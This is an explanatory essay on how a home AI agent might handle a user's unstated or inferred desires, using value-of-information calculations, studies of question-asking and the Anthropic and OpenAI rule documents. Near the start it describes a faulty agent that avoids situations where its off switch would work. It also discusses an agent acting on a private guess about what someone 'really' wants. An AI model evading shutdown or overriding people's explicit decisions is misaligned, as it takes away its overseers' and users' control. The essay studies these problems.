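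An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, since the faulty robot calculates no benefit from obeying. If engineers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can earn 0.9 points on average. But Carey shows that a faulty robot may then avoid situations where the switch would work. He concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have checked, rather than on the whole reward function being right. For the house agent, this could mean a fixed rule that her "no" stops a plan, however confident the agent is in its theory.

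### What her answer can settle

The ask-or-act calculation assumed that her answer would be correct. *CAPTURE* (2026) models an agent that can pay a fixed cost for an answer that is sometimes wrong. If e is the chance that the woman's answer is wrong, then

value of asking = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 30 − 1 = 6 − 16e

Asking is worth 2.8 points if people answer wrongly one time in five, but nothing if they answer wrongly three times in eight. Nobody knows how often people are wrong about questions like this one.

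She can't report whether she unconsciously wants her former partner back, but she can say whether she would stand by such a desire and whether she wants the agent to do anything about it. The agent needs only those answers to decide whether to book the table, so her "no" should stop the booking, even though it doesn't show that the theory is false. A "yes" is harder to rely on, given the choice blindness experiments.

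The question may also do harm. A one-point deduction is reasonable for asking about the dishwasher, but hearing that the agent has inferred she may be pining for someone could ruin her evening. Suppose this would lower the value of asking by another 25 points if she doesn't endorse the desire. Asking is then worth 7 − 1 − 0.3 × 25 = −1.5, so the agent should say nothing. The question could also make her wonder whether she misses him, and she might begin to. The agent would then have caused the desire it was trying to detect, and it couldn't take the question back.

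The agent could ask about her surroundings instead of her motives, for example whether she would like her phone to charge in another room at night. She can answer this whatever the messages mean to her, and the question doesn't reveal that anyone has counted them. When she first sets up the agent, it could also ask whether she wants to hear about patterns it notices, so that she would decide before any particular pattern could embarrass her.

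### How well models ask

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) had language models ask people open-ended questions about what they wanted. This sometimes captured their preferences more accurately, and with less effort on their part, than learning from labelled examples or having them write their own prompts.

Models seem to be worse at working out which questions matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. In one task, vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, which changed the best plan, and vehicle 2 had to be back by 10:40, which didn't. When models received all the facts at the start, 5–28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58–98% when they had to ask. They uncovered 39–52%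 of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar facts that made no difference, so they were only slightly better than chance at asking about the facts that mattered.

The operator answered only questions about specific things, so models couldn't just ask "any other constraints?" That made the task harder than many real conversations. But the woman in effect follows a similar rule, because she won't think to mention her sister's calls until the agent asks about calls.

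Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Even so, when the agent could revise its plan up to twice, the share of impossible plans fell from 33% to 8% on the 22 tasks in this comparison. People can apparently guide an agent fairly well by rejecting its plans, even if they don't explain what is wrong.

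But asking questions can make people check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. In two of each person's three tasks, the assistant's answer broke a stated requirement. People who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones.

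Participants were especially likely to miss mistakes close to what the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, respect their answer, and still miss the one-week deadline for installation. The researchers never told participants to look for errors, so people might be more careful with their own money. Still, if the agent asks the woman about her phone and then rearranges her whole evening, she may approve the plan because she feels it listened. Showing her exactly what will change would be safer than relying on her earlier answer.

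### What the companies tell their models

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules that bear on hidden wants. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lists five things that Claude should pay attention to when someone makes a request:

| What Claude should consider | Anthropic's explanation or example | What it might mean for the house agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | The specific outcome the person is asking for | Make tonight calmer |
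| Final goals | Point out other bugs in a program, but don't necessarily fix them | Mention that she could mute work messages at weekends too |
| Background desiderata, or unstated standards | Don't switch to another programming language | Let her sister's calls through |
| Autonomy | Voice doubts about how the user wants a bug fixed, then fix it that way | Leave the old messages alone if she says so |
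| Wellbeing | Notice the stress of a user who fears losing their job | Notice that she is sleeping badly |

An unconscious wish for a reunion would fit best under final goals, but Anthropic's warning about what users "really" want counts against acting on it. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but they also say a model can be annoying when it asks too many questions on simple tasks. They see real downsides to being unhelpful, so Claude can't assume that doing nothing is safe. They mostly leave Claude to weigh these considerations, and a reader can't tell from the list alone what it would do with the 27 nights.

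OpenAI bases its Model Spec of October 2026 on "faithfulness to human intent", Newsroom America reports. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that deals most directly with hidden wants. In it, OpenAI criticises models that follow instructions only literally, but also a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might feel after learning more or thinking longer, and may raise this with them, for instance if they might regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made.

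OpenAI's rule is stricter than the ask-or-act calculation, under which the agent should book the table once it is 97% sure that she would approve. Under OpenAI's rule, even a confident prediction doesn't count as her decision. She will sometimes lose a point to a needless question, but the rule protects her from an agent that is 97% sure and wrong. The calculation can't do that because it depends on the agent's confidence being accurate.

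According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the Spec also has a new section on context that tells models not to use information merely because they have it, and to keep what a user said separate from what the model inferred. A single request doesn't establish a lasting preference, and an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction from someone with the same or greater authority. In unclear, sensitive or costly cases, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

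Mowshowitz considers the Spec solid but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't help a model learn what to do in hard cases. The angry email is arguably one of the obvious examples, since hardly anyone would mind a chance to reread it. The woman's case is harder because OpenAI's values conflict. Honesty is a reason to tell her what the agent has noticed, but care for her may be a reason to say nothing. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, though he reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus saw no practical difference.

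OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own idea of what benefits society, because the company would then be judging moral questions for everyone. The same worry applies when an agent infers what one woman truly wants from her evenings, since its idea of her desires could easily be its makers' idea of a good life.

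These documents describe what the companies intend, which isn't always what their models do. Anthropic warns that Claude may not live up to its constitution, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### A lamp that grants nothing

The AI researcher David Bau (2025), in *The Two Merchants*, suggests that machines should help people understand their wants before anyone tries to satisfy them. He had Claude read his research and writing, then asked it to criticise how the field thinks about alignment. Claude wrote a parable about two merchants who sell magic lamps. The first holds a genie that works out people's deepest desires from how they behave and grants them without a word. The second grants nothing, but its light shows people how their choices connect to the consequences.

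Most people buy the first lamp, and years later they live in beautiful, empty palaces. Those who snacked when nervous have endless sweets, and those who avoided their neighbours have solitude. The people with the second lamp live more simply and have learned which wishes are worth making. Bau says that AI researchers are busy building the first lamp, although people don't really know what they want. He would like AI to help people think.

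The parable is unfair to the first lamp. The merchant promises to grant what people truly want, but the genie relies on revealed preferences and mistakenly grants whatever their habits suggest. A genie that could tell nervous snacking from a love of sweets would have done better. The second lamp is also more reliable than any real system, because everything it shows is true. A real agent can show the woman her 27 nights, but it can only guess at the reasons for them.

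Even a true record can influence her, since somebody has to choose what to include. A chart of her late nights next to the message count would make it seem that she should stop, while a chart of her evenings alone might make it seem that she should call him. A lamp that grants nothing would also leave the dishwasher running at nine. The agent can instead grant the clear parts of her wish and show her the record of the rest, if she wants to see it.

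### Undoing mistakes

In the ask-or-act calculation, a wrong guess did 30 points of harm. If she could easily undo the agent's action, the harm might be only 2. Acting would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 points, slightly more than asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the value of asking first with the value of acting and trying again after a correction. The agent can therefore reschedule the dishwasher for noon, tell her, and change it back if she objects.

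But she can correct only what she notices, and some changes are harder to undo than they look. Removing the old messages from the bedroom screen takes a second, but it won't remove a craving that the display has strengthened. The agent can cancel the restaurant table until Friday evening, but it can't undo her former partner seeing her walk in. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks it to.

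*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognize when not to act, groups cases by how early an agent could tell that it should stop. Sometimes the request alone is enough, and sometimes the agent must also check which tools it has. The restaurant plan belongs to the second group if the agent has no way to find out whether the former partner would agree to a meeting. In other cases, the agent finds the reason to stop only after it starts searching. It might see in her calendar that she changed gyms to avoid him. Searching further can prevent a mistake, but it also means reading more about her private life.

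### Disclosure and privacy

KIberblick reports that under the new Spec, models should answer fully and accurately when users ask how they used context. That helps only if the woman thinks to ask, and she has no reason to ask about a guess she doesn't know the agent has made. Mowshowitz summarizes the same section as saying that models should work context into their answers silently or naturally where they can. This is fine for remembering that she is a vegetarian, but if the agent silently uses a guess about her love life, she may never find out why her evenings have changed.

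Announcing every guess could hurt her, as the calculation about an upsetting question showed. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to keep a list of its inferences, with the evidence for each, that she can open, correct or delete when she chooses. The agent should tell her the list exists and shouldn't act on a sensitive entry until she has approved it. The list would also help keep the agent from gradually treating a guess as a fact.

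Such a list needs to be kept from other people. In the Spec's example, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model mustn't reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The old messages are also a problem because half of the conversation belongs to the former partner, who never agreed to let an agent analyse it. KIberblick advises companies to keep other people's personal data out of a model's memory.

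The best protection is often not to make the inference. Holding back loses little here, because even more data from the woman's logs couldn't show whether she wants her former partner back. The agent could store "prefers her phone out of the bedroom" if she says so, and never record "misses former partner". If her flatmate or a lawyer in the dispute over money got hold of her profile, they would find her preference about the phone but no guess about her feelings for her former partner.
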